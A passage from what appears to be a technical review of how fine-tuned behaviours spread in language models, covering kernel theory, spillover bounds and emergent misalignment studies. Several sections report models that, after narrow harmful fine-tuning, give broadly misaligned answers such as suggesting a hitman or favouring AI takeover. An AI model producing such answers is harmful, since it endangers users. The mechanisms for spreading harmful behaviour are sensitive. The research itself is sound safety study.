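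The diagonal network also resets its readout and starts fine-tuning from a score of 0, whereas a language model normally keeps its output layer and already has some tendency to refuse. The formula for $s_d$ therefore cannot directly give a language model's breadth, but a developer can still measure which prompts respond together at the pretrained weights.

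## How much of a behaviour's breadth is set before fine-tuning?

In the language models tested so far, the pretrained weights and the fine-tuning data partly determine a behaviour's breadth before fine-tuning begins. After harmful fine-tuning, models tend to give the most harmful replies to prompts that the original model already represented as similar to the training data. This pattern is clear in averages but much weaker for individual prompts, so breadth may still change during training.

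A model can generalise widely without learning new features, because a fixed kernel can be broad from the start. If every prompt has a kernel value of 4 with itself and 3.6 with every other prompt, training on a single bomb request changes the model's output on every other prompt 0.9 times as much as its output on that request.

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) gives an example in which a fixed kernel generalises to new tasks as well as new inputs. Each input is a short list of worked examples that follow a hidden linear rule, followed by a question to which the model must apply the same rule. In one setting, the training data contained only 16 different rules. With a moderate number of training inputs, kernel regression approached the accuracy of the best general method on rules outside the training data. With far more inputs, according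 to the paper's theory, its predictions move towards the 16 training rules and its error on new rules rises again. Reaching the general solution doesn't require feature learning, though feature learning can reach it with less data.

### A lower bound on spillover

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues proved in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* (2026) that lazy fine-tuning must change a model's outputs on other inputs if the gradients overlap in a particular way. Their theorem covers models with several outputs, but one output $f(x)$ is enough to show how it works.

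Each of the $m$ fine-tuning examples has a gradient at the pretrained weights. The fine-tuning tangent space is the set of all linear combinations of these gradients. If the gradients stay fixed, gradient descent can move the parameters only within this space.

Now choose a set of evaluation prompts whose outputs should not change. A small step along a direction $v$ changes the output on an evaluation prompt $x'$ by $\nabla f(x')\cdot v$ per unit of movement. The tangent-space overlap $\gamma$ is the smallest typical effect that any direction in the fine-tuning tangent space has on these prompts:

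$$\gamma^2=\min_{v}\ \operatorname{E}_{x'}\Bigl[\bigl(\nabla f(x')\cdot v\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

where $v$ ranges over the directions of length 1 in that space. The spillover is half the average squared change in output on the evaluation prompts.

In a model that is linear in its parameters, the bound takes only a few steps to derive. Let $r$ be the list of gaps that training must close on the $m$ examples, and let $\sigma$ be the most that a parameter step of length 1 can change their outputs, taken together. To close the gaps, the parameters must move a distance of at least $\|r\|/\sigma$. They move within the tangent space, so each unit of distance changes the evaluation outputs by at least $\gamma$, in the root-mean-square sense. Therefore

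$$\text{spillover}\;\ge\;\frac12\left(\frac{\gamma\,\|r\|}{\sigma}\right)^2 .$$

With the kernel values used earlier, the bomb request's kernel value with itself is 4, so its gradient has length 2 and $\sigma=2$. To raise its score by 1, the parameters must move by 0.5. The kernel value between the bomb and ransomware requests is 2, so if the ransomware request is the only evaluation prompt, $\gamma=2/2=1$. The bound gives a spillover of 0.125. The actual change on the ransomware request is 0.5, and half its square is also 0.125.

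With one training example, the bound is always exact, and $\gamma/\sigma$ is the root-mean-square of the response profile over the evaluation prompts. The theorem therefore extends the fixed ratio of lazy training to several examples, but as an inequality. Spillover also differs from breadth because it ignores the sign of each change. If training raises refusal by 0.5 on one evaluation prompt and lowers it by 0.5 on another, the breadth is zero but the spillover is 0.125.

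For nonlinear models, Awasthi and colleagues proved a bound of the same form, with an unspecified constant in place of the ½. The proof assumes squared-error loss, gradient descent with small steps, and far fewer examples than parameters. The examples' gradients must be clearly independent of one another and change smoothly as the parameters move. The starting gap between outputs and targets must also be small enough to keep training lazy. The linear argument could fail because the tangent space turns during training and the outputs curve. But the errors from both shrink with the square of the starting gap, while the main effect shrinks only in proportion to it, so the main effect is larger when the gap is small.

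The bound weakens as the fine-tuning set grows, because $\gamma$ depends on the single direction with the least effect on the evaluation prompts. Suppose the developer adds a second training example whose gradient is at right angles to the ransomware request's. Then $\gamma$ is 0 and the theorem guarantees nothing, although training on the bomb request still changes the model's response to the ransomware request as much as before. A set of several thousand examples is likely to contain such directions. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to how much spillover the set will cause, even if the same mechanism produces that spillover.

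### When input distance gives the wrong answer

Awasthi and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning changes a model's outputs less on inputs further from the fine-tuning data. They used a linear model, a network with one hidden layer, and a model with a single attention layer. They trained each model on 5,000 inputs from two populations, A and B. They then fine-tuned it on between 8 and 100 inputs from A with altered labels, and measured how much its outputs on B changed.

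In one set of experiments, the inputs of each population lay near a six-dimensional subspace of an 80-dimensional space, and the number of directions the two subspaces shared varied from zero to six. With 32 fine-tuning examples, the average squared change on B in the attention model rose from 0.006 when no directions were shared to 0.149 when all six were, and in the linear model it rose from 0.003 to 0.156. The tangent-space overlap, computed from the gradients before fine-tuning, rose along with the change on B.

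In another set, the populations had the same centre but B had a larger variance, in some cases by a factor of 64 or more. Inputs from B were much further from the fine-tuning examples, yet fine-tuning changed their outputs more. In the linear model, this happens because a larger input responds more strongly to the same change in the weights. This is a rather special way of being far away, but it shows that it can be wrong to expect fine-tuning to have less effect on more distant inputs.

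A penalty on distance from the pretrained weights substantially reduced the parameters' movement, but large spillover remained where the overlap was high. This is expected from the theorem, since a penalty shortens the step without necessarily changing its direction. The experiments used small models and synthetic data, with only 50 training steps. They did not test whether the overlap predicts spillover in a large language model.

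### Emergent misalignment

The most studied case of a behaviour spreading widely in language models is emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful or faulty examples. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every reply contained an undisclosed security flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks. It also gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, such as suggesting a hitman to a user who complained about her husband. On a selection of such questions, its answers were misaligned 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model.

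Fine-tuning on secure code had no similar effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. The replies in this last case were identical to the original insecure ones, so the spread depends on how the model processes the whole exchange and not just on the text it learns to write.

The form of the question also affected how often models gave misaligned answers. Betley and colleagues trained other models to continue number sequences with numbers that have sinister associations, such as 666. These models gave misaligned answers most often when the test questions imitated the structure of the training prompts. Asking the insecure-code models to answer in a Python template also raised the rate of misaligned answers, even in models that showed no misalignment on the original questions.

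They found the same effect in a base model, which has only been pretrained, so whatever makes the spread possible can already be present at the end of pretraining.

### Predicting harmful replies before fine-tuning

If similarity to the training data matters, we should be able to measure it before fine-tuning. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) did so in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* for 12 combinations of model and dataset. They used six models with 14 to 32 billion parameters and four datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. They fine-tuned all the weights for one to three passes over roughly 5,000 or 6,000 examples.

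The test set was 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations. Li and colleagues kept only prompts that had drawn a clearly harmful reply from a small model told to be evil, so that a harmful reply to each was possible. Before fine-tuning the model under study, they recorded its hidden activity in a middle layer at the last token of each training and test prompt. They took the average activity over the training prompts as the centre of the training data, and defined a test prompt's distance as 1 minus the cosine between its activity and that centre. After fine-tuning, a judge model scored each reply for harmfulness from 0 to 100.

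Prompts that were closer to the training data before fine-tuning tended to get more harmful replies after it. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over the 12 settings. The pattern was almost absent in the same models' replies before fine-tuning, where the correlation was only −0.07.

Li and colleagues also rewrote bad medical advice as code, so that a question about blood donation became a request to complete a function, and rewrote insecure code as conversational advice. On everyday test questions, the code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average than the advice versions. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the training data themselves, but the rewriting may also have changed the content slightly. In one of their examples, only the conversational version dismisses a safer option as fussy.

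### How much the correlation can bear

Distance between activations is related to the tangent kernel, because one part of the kernel is an inner product of activations, but the kernel also depends on the later layers and the replies. If the replies to the same questions gave good medical advice instead, every distance would be unchanged, but there would be no harmful behaviour to spread. The distance can therefore suggest where an effect will be strongest, but not what the effect will be.

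The correlation also depends on how distance is measured. With straight-line distance instead of the cosine, it changed sign in the Gemma model that Li and colleagues had trained on insecure code. Activations in this model pointed in nearly the same direction but varied widely in size, and prompts with larger activations drew more harmful replies. An inner product grows with the size of the activations, so a kernel could produce this pattern, as in the experiment with the more spread-out population. However, transformers rescale activations before using them, which weakens this argument.

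Li and colleagues' main results come from whichever layer gave the best correlation, and picking the best of many layers can make a useless measure look informative. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested other predictors this way in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, and even a random one reached a correlation of about 0.4. Selection alone is still unlikely to explain Li and colleagues' correlation of −0.73. They computed their correlations over about 42 groups of up to 20 prompts each. With that many groups, the best of 64 independent layers would show about −0.37 if the true correlation were zero everywhere. Their results were also negative across many layers.

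Grouping the prompts makes the relationship look tighter than it is for single prompts, because averaging 20 prompts at similar distances removes most of the variation unrelated to distance. If the relationship is roughly linear, a correlation of −0.73 across groups corresponds to about −0.23 across individual prompts, so distance would account for about 5% of the variation in their scores. Some of the remaining variation is noise from the judge, whose scores correlated with human ratings at 0.60.

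In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter models with LoRA and averaged the scores of 50 or 100 replies to each question, which removes much of the noise. They then tried to predict these averages from the model's activations on each question before fine-tuning, using many directions in activation space instead of a single distance. The predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions. A substantial part of what makes one question draw worse answers than another can therefore be predicted before fine-tuning, but at least half of the variation remained unexplained.

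They also point out that the same model gets different scores on individual questions when it is fine-tuned on different datasets, so the starting model alone does not determine the outcome. A fixed kernel also implies this, because each training set involves different kernel values.

The open-endedness of the test prompts is a partial confound, because a request for a poem or for advice leaves more room for a harmful reply than a request to translate a sentence. On the three advice datasets, the more open-ended prompts also lay closer to the training data, so distance may partly reflect open-endedness. On insecure code, which accounts for four of the 12 settings, Li and colleagues found no strong link between open-endedness and distance, yet distance still predicted harmfulness.

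To check whether any source of harmful behaviour would produce the same pattern, they compared fine-tuning on insecure code with two ways of prompting an unmodified model to be evil. The table gives the correlation between distance and harmfulness on 2,000 unfiltered prompts.

| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Evil instructions | Eight evil examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | +0.23 |
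| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | +0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | +0.69 | +0.72 |

On average the pattern is specific to fine-tuning, and Li and colleagues use it to argue that emergent misalignment is not a complete switch to an evil persona. The Olmo model is an exception because evil instructions produced the same correlation as fine-tuning did, so the correlation in this model is weak evidence of how the effects of training spread.

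Distance also does not reliably predict the effects of small changes in wording. Adding one or a few random tokens to the end of a question hardly affects its meaning, but the average harmfulness of the replies could differ by 50 to 75 points between versions of one question. Distance did little better on paraphrases. Li and colleagues then fitted a direction in the original model's activation space to the harmfulness scores on the 822 prompts. This direction predicted the effects of new wordings with correlations between 0.33 and 0.75. The original activations therefore contain information about these differences, but one has to fine-tune a model first to find the direction.

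Even a perfect rank correlation would not rule out feature learning. Suppose the response profile on three prompts is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 early in training and 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 later. The breadth has risen from 0.33 to 0.60, but the order of the prompts is the same, so the same distances predict the ranking equally well at both times.

### Overlapping feature directions

Li and colleagues' distance describes which prompts a behaviour reaches but doesn't explain why. One explanation is that the model stores different features in overlapping directions of its hidden activity. Suppose fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens activity along a direction $u$, and activity along a direction $v$ represents harmful intent, where both directions have length 1. Adding an amount $a$ along $u$ raises the activity along $v$ by $a\,(u\cdot v)$. If $u\cdot v=0.3$, adding 10 along $u$ raises the activity along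 $v$ by 3, and adding 20 raises it by 6.

The ratio stays the same as long as the directions do, so this account fits the lazy regime. It also fits feature learning if training turns the directions towards each other. If $u\cdot v$ grew from 0.3 to 0.5, the behaviour would widen, and the starting overlap would not explain the increase.

Some evidence supports the version with fixed directions. Zhang and colleagues describe work by Minegishi and colleagues, who found that training data, including the replies, overlap with a direction that pushes the model's outputs towards harm. Zhang and colleagues also compared activations before and after fine-tuning, and found that training and test prompts shifted in fairly similar directions. At the last token of the prompt, the test prompts that overlapped most with the training prompts before fine-tuning also shifted most like them. But similar shifts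 in direction do not show how much the behaviour changed, or whether the overlap changed during training.

There is less support for a single harmful direction shared by every dataset. Li and colleagues extracted the direction that separates misaligned from ordinary activity in several fine-tuned models. In Olmo, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine similarity of −0.04. In the model trained on medical advice, removing the medical-advice direction cut the rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. Which features overlap therefore depends on the data, including its format.

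### Tokens that every prompt shares

A trained behaviour could also spread between questions that are not similar. Chat software wraps every question in a template, with a fixed prefix that usually includes a standard system message, and a few fixed tokens after the question. Zhao, Wu and colleagues, in *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization*, propose that fine-tuning attaches the new behaviour partly to these shared tokens, which then carry it to every other question.

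They fine-tuned two models on incorrect financial advice and tested them on general questions. The table gives the average alignment score, from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

| Change to the fine-tuned model or its input | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 40.8 |
| Similar tokens in place of ten tokens of the question | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| Similar tokens in place of ten tokens of the prefix | 73.2 | 65.5 |
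| Original model's stored values for the prefix | 86.5 | 90.4 |

The last row is the most informative. A transformer stores keys and values for each token, which later tokens read through attention. Zhao and colleagues replaced the prefix's keys and values with those from the model before fine-tuning and changed nothing else. Most of the misalignment on general questions thus passed through the prefix's keys and values, which cannot depend on what the user asks because the prefix comes before the question.

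The location varies between models. In Qwen3-8B, restoring the template's prefix did not help, but restoring the tokens after the question did. Zhao and colleagues suggest this may be because its developers trained it with varied system messages. When Zhao and colleagues removed the prefix during fine-tuning, this did not reliably prevent misalignment, which then seemed to depend on the tokens after the question.

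The same mechanism applies to refusal. A model fine-tuned to refuse questions about finance also refused 91% of unrelated questions. When training penalised changes to the prefix's keys and values, the model refused 47% of the unrelated questions and still refused every finance question. This penalty restricts particular changes that affect every prompt, unlike a general penalty on distance from the starting weights. Awasthi and colleagues similarly argue that safer fine-tuning needs to control the direction of an update as well as its size.

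Even with a fixed kernel, shared tokens can give every pair of prompts a common part in their gradients, just as a feature common to all domains does. If the bomb request has a kernel value of 4 with itself, and 3.2 of that comes from the template, then the response on a hurricane question is 0.8 times the response on the bomb request, even if the two questions have nothing else in common. This would make a behaviour broad from the first step, and more training on the same data would not make it broader.

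But the experiments do not rule out feature learning. Restoring the prefix shows that its representations had changed enough to affect the replies, although it does not show whether the tangent kernel changed, because lazy training can change the replies too. Zhao and colleagues found the effect after training on as few as 50 examples, which fits a bias that the template could carry from the start. Measuring the response profile in the first few steps would test this more directly.

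The shared-token account alone predicts a similar effect on every question, but Li and colleagues found that the effect depended on the question. Both could be right if the template produces a minimum effect on every question and the similarity of the questions adds to it.

### The same fine-tuning from different checkpoints

If the starting weights affect how broadly a behaviour spreads, the same fine-tuning should spread it differently from different starting points. Wen and colleagues tested this on pretraining checkpoints of OLMo3-32B, a model whose developers released its intermediate weights and data.

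They first gave the checkpoints simple tests in which a superficial pattern competes with the right answer. In one, the answers to a series of sums happen to be 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the next sum breaks the sequence. The model's accuracy was 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion, while its scores on ordinary benchmarks remained stable. A single further training step hardly changed the results at a given checkpoint, so these swings were more than random variation between individual updates.

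Wen and colleagues then chose a checkpoint that did well on these tests, at 4.5 trillion tokens, and one that did badly, at 4.9 trillion. They fine-tuned both on the same mathematics data and tested them on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% and the later one 29.8%. After general fine-tuning that included 1,000 safety examples, the earlier checkpoint was also more robust to attacks that supply the opening words of a harmful reply, scoring 53% against the later one's 21%.

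Fine-tuning on insecure code gave a less orderly result. The same data made some checkpoints more likely to choose misaligned answers (a positive response profile on the test questions) and others slightly less likely (a negative one), and the direction switched repeatedly over the course of pretraining.

Only the starting weights differed, so these results support the idea that part of a behaviour's breadth is set before fine-tuning. More pretraining can change that part, since another 400 billion tokens made the same mathematics training less useful for science. In a small follow-up experiment, Wen and colleagues continued pretraining on data selected for its effect on one of the simple tests, and could steer the model towards either the superficial pattern or the right answer. Most feature learning takes place during pretraining, which would explain why the similarity structure keeps changing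 then, even if it stays nearly fixed in a short fine-tuning run afterwards.

The GPQA comparison measures the spread of the training only indirectly. Wen and colleagues picked the two checkpoints because they differed, so the gap is probably larger than it would be for a random pair. The difference in final scores also reflects any difference in the checkpoints' scientific ability before training and in how much mathematics each one learned.

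A behaviour's breadth can depend on the starting weights even when training isn't lazy, because different starting weights can lead a model to learn different features during fine-tuning, as in the diagonal network of Anguita and colleagues. Fine-tuning a linearised copy of each OLMo3 checkpoint would show how much of the gap the starting kernels alone can explain.

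## Does longer fine-tuning broaden behaviour in language models?

Longer fine-tuning can broaden or narrow a behaviour. In the clearest case of broadening, a model made several passes over the same mathematics problems. Relative to its progress in mathematics, it gained more in science and coding during the later passes than during the first. Other models did best on untrained tasks early in training and then got worse at them. We do not know whether changes in the tangent kernel caused any of these results.

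### A dip and a recovery

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with 14 billion parameters, on 20,480 mathematics problems. A larger model wrote the solutions, which included long passages of reasoning, and the researchers kept only those with correct answers. They trained for eight epochs of 80 steps each. The table gives average scores over three random seeds.

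| Test | Before | Step 20 | Step 80 (one epoch) | Step 640 (eight epochs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 77.8% | 68.2% | 90.6% | 95.3% |
| AIME24 (competition mathematics) | 14.7% | 24.3% | 48.3% | 66.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 41.8% | 29.3% | 46.1% | 63.4% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 37.5% | 15.5% | 42.0% | 54.5% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 61.8% | 40.8% | 71.5% | 74.2% |
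| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.2% | 35.6% | 58.2% | 68.4% |

After one epoch, the model was much better at mathematics, only slightly better at science and coding, and worse at following instructions. In 2025, Huan and colleagues trained for a similarly short time and reported that mathematics training transferred poorly to other tasks. After eight epochs, every score in the table was above its starting value.

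The low point at step 20 coincided with a surge in reply length. On science questions, the average reply grew from about 1,000 tokens to 23,000, then shrank to 9,000 by the end of training. Replies could not exceed 32,768 tokens, so many probably stopped before reaching an answer.

The dip also affected mathematics. In another model, Granite-4.1-8B, the MATH500 score fell from 74.5% to 20.1% before climbing to 92.9%. The low point is therefore a sign of general disruption rather than of a strong but narrow skill. Its depth depends on how training starts. In a 16-epoch run with a slower rise in learning rate, the science score did not fall below 39.1% at any tested checkpoint, although the score for following instructions still fell to 41.4%.

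### Did the breadth grow, or only the strength?

Ren and colleagues report accuracies, which do not separate breadth from strength. We can roughly separate the two by converting each accuracy to log-odds and using the average change on the two mathematics tests as the strength. The strength was 1.35 after one epoch and 2.09 after eight. The table shows the change on each of the other tests divided by the strength.

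| Test | Relative change after one epoch | Relative change after eight epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Broad knowledge | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Following instructions | −0.19 | 0.09 |

On three of the four tests, the response grew relative to the gain in mathematics. Between the first epoch and the last, the log-odds on science rose 0.96 times as much as those on mathematics. The model had seen every training problem by step 80, so new data cannot explain this growth.

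These ratios only approximate breadth, because accuracy averages over easy and hard questions and also depends on whether the model finishes its replies. Replies to science questions still averaged 17,000 tokens after one epoch, so part of the later gain may come from the model learning to finish them.

Under the lazy account, the model is slower to learn some parts of the solutions, and those parts happen to be useful in other subjects. Ren and colleagues provide some support for this. They compared how well the trained 14B model and a trained 1.7B model predicted the solutions in the training data. The larger model's advantage was greatest on words such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", which often mark a change of approach. If changes of approach are hard to learn and matter in every subject, science scores would rise late even with a fixed kernel, just as refusal rose late on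 the Welsh ransomware request.

Under the feature-learning account, the model develops new features for checking and backtracking, and training on a mathematics problem then affects its behaviour on science problems more than before. Ren and colleagues found that correct replies contained more self-checking as scores recovered, but this fits both the lazy and feature-learning accounts.

Simple amplification, in which every log-odds grows in fixed proportion, fits the figures less well. It is hard to rule out completely, because an answer depends on thousands of token choices, and accuracy can fall and recover even if the underlying scores all move steadily in one direction. The evidence therefore supports real widening but does not favour either explanation of it. We also cannot assume that the kernel stayed fixed, because Wang and colleagues found little kernel drift in runs that were probably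 much shorter than 640 steps.

### Conditions on the data and the model

The recovery depended on good solutions and on the model's ability. Ren and colleagues trained the 14B model on the same problems with short human-written solutions of mixed quality. After eight epochs, its coding score had fallen from 37.5% to 20.4% and its science score from 41.8% to 38.4%. With the original long solutions, the 14B model gained 17 points in coding, the 8B model gained 2 and the 1.7B model lost 2.

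These failures are weak evidence about breadth, because neither model had gained a mathematical skill that could have spread. The 14B model's MATH500 score fell by 3 points with the human-written solutions, and the 1.7B model's score fell by about 3 points with the long solutions.

Fine-tuning can improve a model's scores in other subjects without teaching it about them. Ren and colleagues trained the 14B model on solutions to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model's science score rose to 53.0% and its coding score to 43.8%. The solutions contain hardly any science, but they contain a lot of trial, error and checking.

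### More passes or more varied data?

One comparison by Ren and colleagues comes close to separating the effects of repetition and variety. Two runs each took 640 steps with 32 examples per step. One made eight passes over about 2,500 problems, and the other made a single pass over all 20,480. The run with repeated problems scored higher in science (59.9% against 46.8%) and on AIME24 (61.7% against 48.0%).

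Repetition also improved mathematics, so a fair comparison requires matched strength. The table uses the same rough log-odds scale as before and adds two checkpoints from the main run, which made eight passes over the full set with 256 examples per step.

| Run | Strength | Relative change in science |
|---|---|---|
| One pass over 20,480 problems | 1.50 | 0.14 |
| Main run, step 80 | 1.35 | 0.13 |
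| Eight passes over about 2,500 problems | 1.95 | 0.38 |
| Main run, step 320 | 1.94 | 0.38 |

The runs lie close to a single curve. Repetition seems to have moved the model further along that curve, and using eight times as many problems made no visible difference to breadth at the same strength. But all the problems were mathematical, so the comparison does not test the prediction that adding new domains widens a behaviour.

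Other studies change the amount of data and the number of steps together. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, trained models on factual questions and found that accuracy was highest after 240 examples and up to 14% lower after 1,920. Every model trained for one epoch, so training on 1,920 examples also took eight times as many steps as training on 240. The decline could come from the extra steps, the extra facts or both.

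### Untrained performance that peaks early

Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, found the opposite pattern. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in the training data, but as 11, 12 and 13 in a version the model was not trained on. Accuracy on the untrained version rose until about checkpoint 140 and then declined, while accuracy on the trained version kept improving. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) describes the same pattern, with a peak about 20% of the way through training.

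The untrained version of the task contradicts the training data, so the falling accuracy may not mean that the skill is narrowing. A model that has firmly learned to count a king as 10 will fail when the prompt sets the king's value to 13. If the behaviour in question is counting face cards as 10, it has spread to prompts where it is wrong, and the falling accuracy may reflect that spread. A fixed kernel could produce the whole accuracy curve if the model learns the format and arithmetic quickly and the card values more slowly.

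Jin and colleagues also ran a test without this conflict. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematical reasoning and compared the checkpoint that did best on benchmarks outside the training task with the final checkpoint.

| Test | Best untrained checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average of six mathematics tests | 59.7 | 62.5 |
| Average of six untrained tests | 55.3 | 51.1 |
| Science (GPQA) | 33.9 | 32.8 |
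| Following instructions (IFEval) | 61.4 | 52.1 |
| Safety | 74.5 | 70.1 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 67.0 | 59.5 |

Most of the decline was in truthfulness and instruction following. Science scores hardly changed, and in a 3-billion-parameter model they rose by 3.6 points over the same period even though the average fell. The decline is therefore better evidence that the model lost other abilities than that its mathematical reasoning became narrower.

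Some of the gap may also be due to chance, because the researchers picked the best checkpoint after seeing the scores. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a median gap of 3.5 points between the best and worst checkpoints of a run, across 75 fine-tuning runs. Jin and colleagues' drop of 4.2 points is not much larger, although it is an average of six tests, which should vary less than a single test.

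Jin and colleagues' analysis of weight matrices offers evidence for the feature-learning account. Each matrix stretches its input by certain amounts (its singular values) along certain directions (its singular vectors). During fine-tuning, the singular values stayed almost constant, while rotations of the singular vectors accompanied the loss of performance on untrained tasks. But a small update can also rotate the singular vectors without changing the tangent kernel much, so the finding does not rule out lazy training.

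The early peak and the late recovery may be compatible. Ren and colleagues produced a dip, a recovery and a late decline in a single run by doubling the learning rate and keeping it constant for most of 16 epochs. Between steps 320 and 1,280, coding accuracy fell from 51.3% to 30.9% and the AIME24 score fell from 56.7% to 37.0%, so the late decline again affected the trained skill too.

### Training curves of emergent misalignment

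Emergent misalignment shows more directly how a behaviour spreads, because researchers can track harmful answers to questions unrelated to the training data. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on either insecure or secure code, with five random seeds, and tested it every 10 steps. They judged sampled answers and also recorded the probability of particular misaligned ones. In one example from *Emergent Misalignment*, a poster by Betley, Tan and colleagues, the model chooses between "AI should help humanity" and "AI should take over humanity". In another, the reply has begun with a wish, and they measured the probability that the next word is "torture".

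At first, these log-probabilities changed quickly in both models. After about 40 steps, they kept rising steadily in the model trained on insecure code but levelled off or fell in the model trained on secure code. The two models' coding had already begun to differ before step 40, and the insecure model kept improving at its task afterwards. Betley and colleagues concluded that stopping training early would not be a simple remedy.

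Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) disagree in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They fine-tuned 12 open models with LoRA on about 5,400 examples of insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both random seeds. In the seven runs where misalignment appeared, the last checkpoint with no statistically significant difference in misalignment from the secure copy had already learned 93% of the coding task on average. Stopping there would have kept at least 90% of the task performance in five of the seven runs.

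The practical advice may be sound for those models, but the delay is weak evidence that the behaviour widened. Misalignment could appear late simply because earlier differences were too small to reach significance. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the largest effect in the study, and its last safe checkpoint came early, at step 8 of 40. Each run also lasted one epoch, so every later step trained the model on new examples.

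Betley and colleagues' log-probabilities avoid the threshold problem on the untrained questions and, for rare answers, are nearly the same as log-odds. But insecure coding is measured on a different scale, so dividing one change by the other would not give the breadth. On the lazy reading, learning to write any code quickly shifts the answers to unrelated questions, and the effect specific to insecure code builds up more slowly. On the feature-learning reading, the model gradually strengthens a feature that insecure code shares with other harmful replies. The steady rise fits this gradual strengthening well, but telling the readings apart would require showing that the ratio of the two changes varied over time.

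*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), one of two studies that trained for several epochs, reports that with supervised fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average misalignment rate was 31.9% after one epoch, 33.0% after two and 33.5% after three. Repeating the data added very little. However, the average combines many pairs of training and test tasks, so it could hide a small change in breadth.

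*BLOCK-EM* (2026) found that a penalty on changes to internal features linked to misalignment suppressed misalignment well for one epoch, but misalignment returned when training continued. The model may have learned new features that weren't subject to the penalty, or slowly strengthened existing ones that the penalty didn't cover.

### Comparing runs at equal training loss

Zhang and colleagues related misalignment to the training loss instead of the number of steps. This is close to a comparison at matched strength, because the loss measures how well the model has learned the trained behaviour. In most of their runs with Qwen and Phi-4 models, each halving of the loss added about the same amount of misalignment.

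A constant response profile would produce a similar relationship. If a behaviour depends on a single choice with log-odds $z$, the training loss is

$$\log(1+e^{-z})\approx e^{-z}$$

when $z$ is large, so the logarithm of the loss is about $-z$. Each time the loss halves, the strength rises by about 0.7. With a fixed profile, the log-odds of misaligned answers to other questions rise by a fixed fraction of that. The result therefore fits amplification without any widening. It is not proof, because real training loss averages over many tokens that have nothing to do with harm, and a judge's score is not a log-odds. In some runs the loss also fell quickly and then levelled off, which made the relationship harder to see.

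Zhang and colleagues then tried to make a model equally good at the training task but less misaligned elsewhere. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. They looked for pairs of runs in which the run with the lower training loss was also better aligned. They found some, but the differences shrank as they tested more questions, which suggests that the differences were mostly noise.

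A lazy model should behave this way, since the schedule mainly changes how fast it moves towards an endpoint set by the starting kernel and the training data. But the result could also arise if every schedule led the model to learn the same new features. Within the range of schedules tested, the results slightly favour the lazy account, because it doesn't require different schedules to happen to produce the same new features.

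Zhang and colleagues' predictions of misalignment from activations recorded before fine-tuning point to the same conclusion. Using one layer at a time, their predictions were 3 to 7.5 points closer to the true scores than guessing the average. But predicting final scores cannot show whether the behaviour broadened during fine-tuning.

### When response length looks like alignment

Experiments on reversing misalignment show that fine-tuning can easily spread something other than the intended behaviour. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. The first stage made the model misaligned on unrelated questions. About 40 safe examples then sharply reduced the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not restore it.

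The safe answers that produced this apparently broad and lasting correction were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, most of the rapid realignment disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the realigned model again.

A fixed kernel could explain this simply. Every reply has a length, so training can change it on almost all prompts at once, well before the model has learned much about safe advice. In the study by Ren and colleagues, the surge in reply length also reached every subject within 20 steps. Feature learning could play a part in either case, but the results can be explained without it. In both cases, the style of the replies spread sooner than the skill or attitude the researchers wanted to measure.

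### What happens to safety along the way

The reasoning and misalignment experiments are relevant to continued safety training only by analogy, because they do not train models to refuse, be honest or follow stated principles. They do not show whether more passes over a fixed set of safe replies would extend the behaviour to new topics, languages or agent tasks. The refusal experiment of Lu and colleagues is closer, but its training mix also includes answered prompts, so it does not isolate the effect of longer refusal training.

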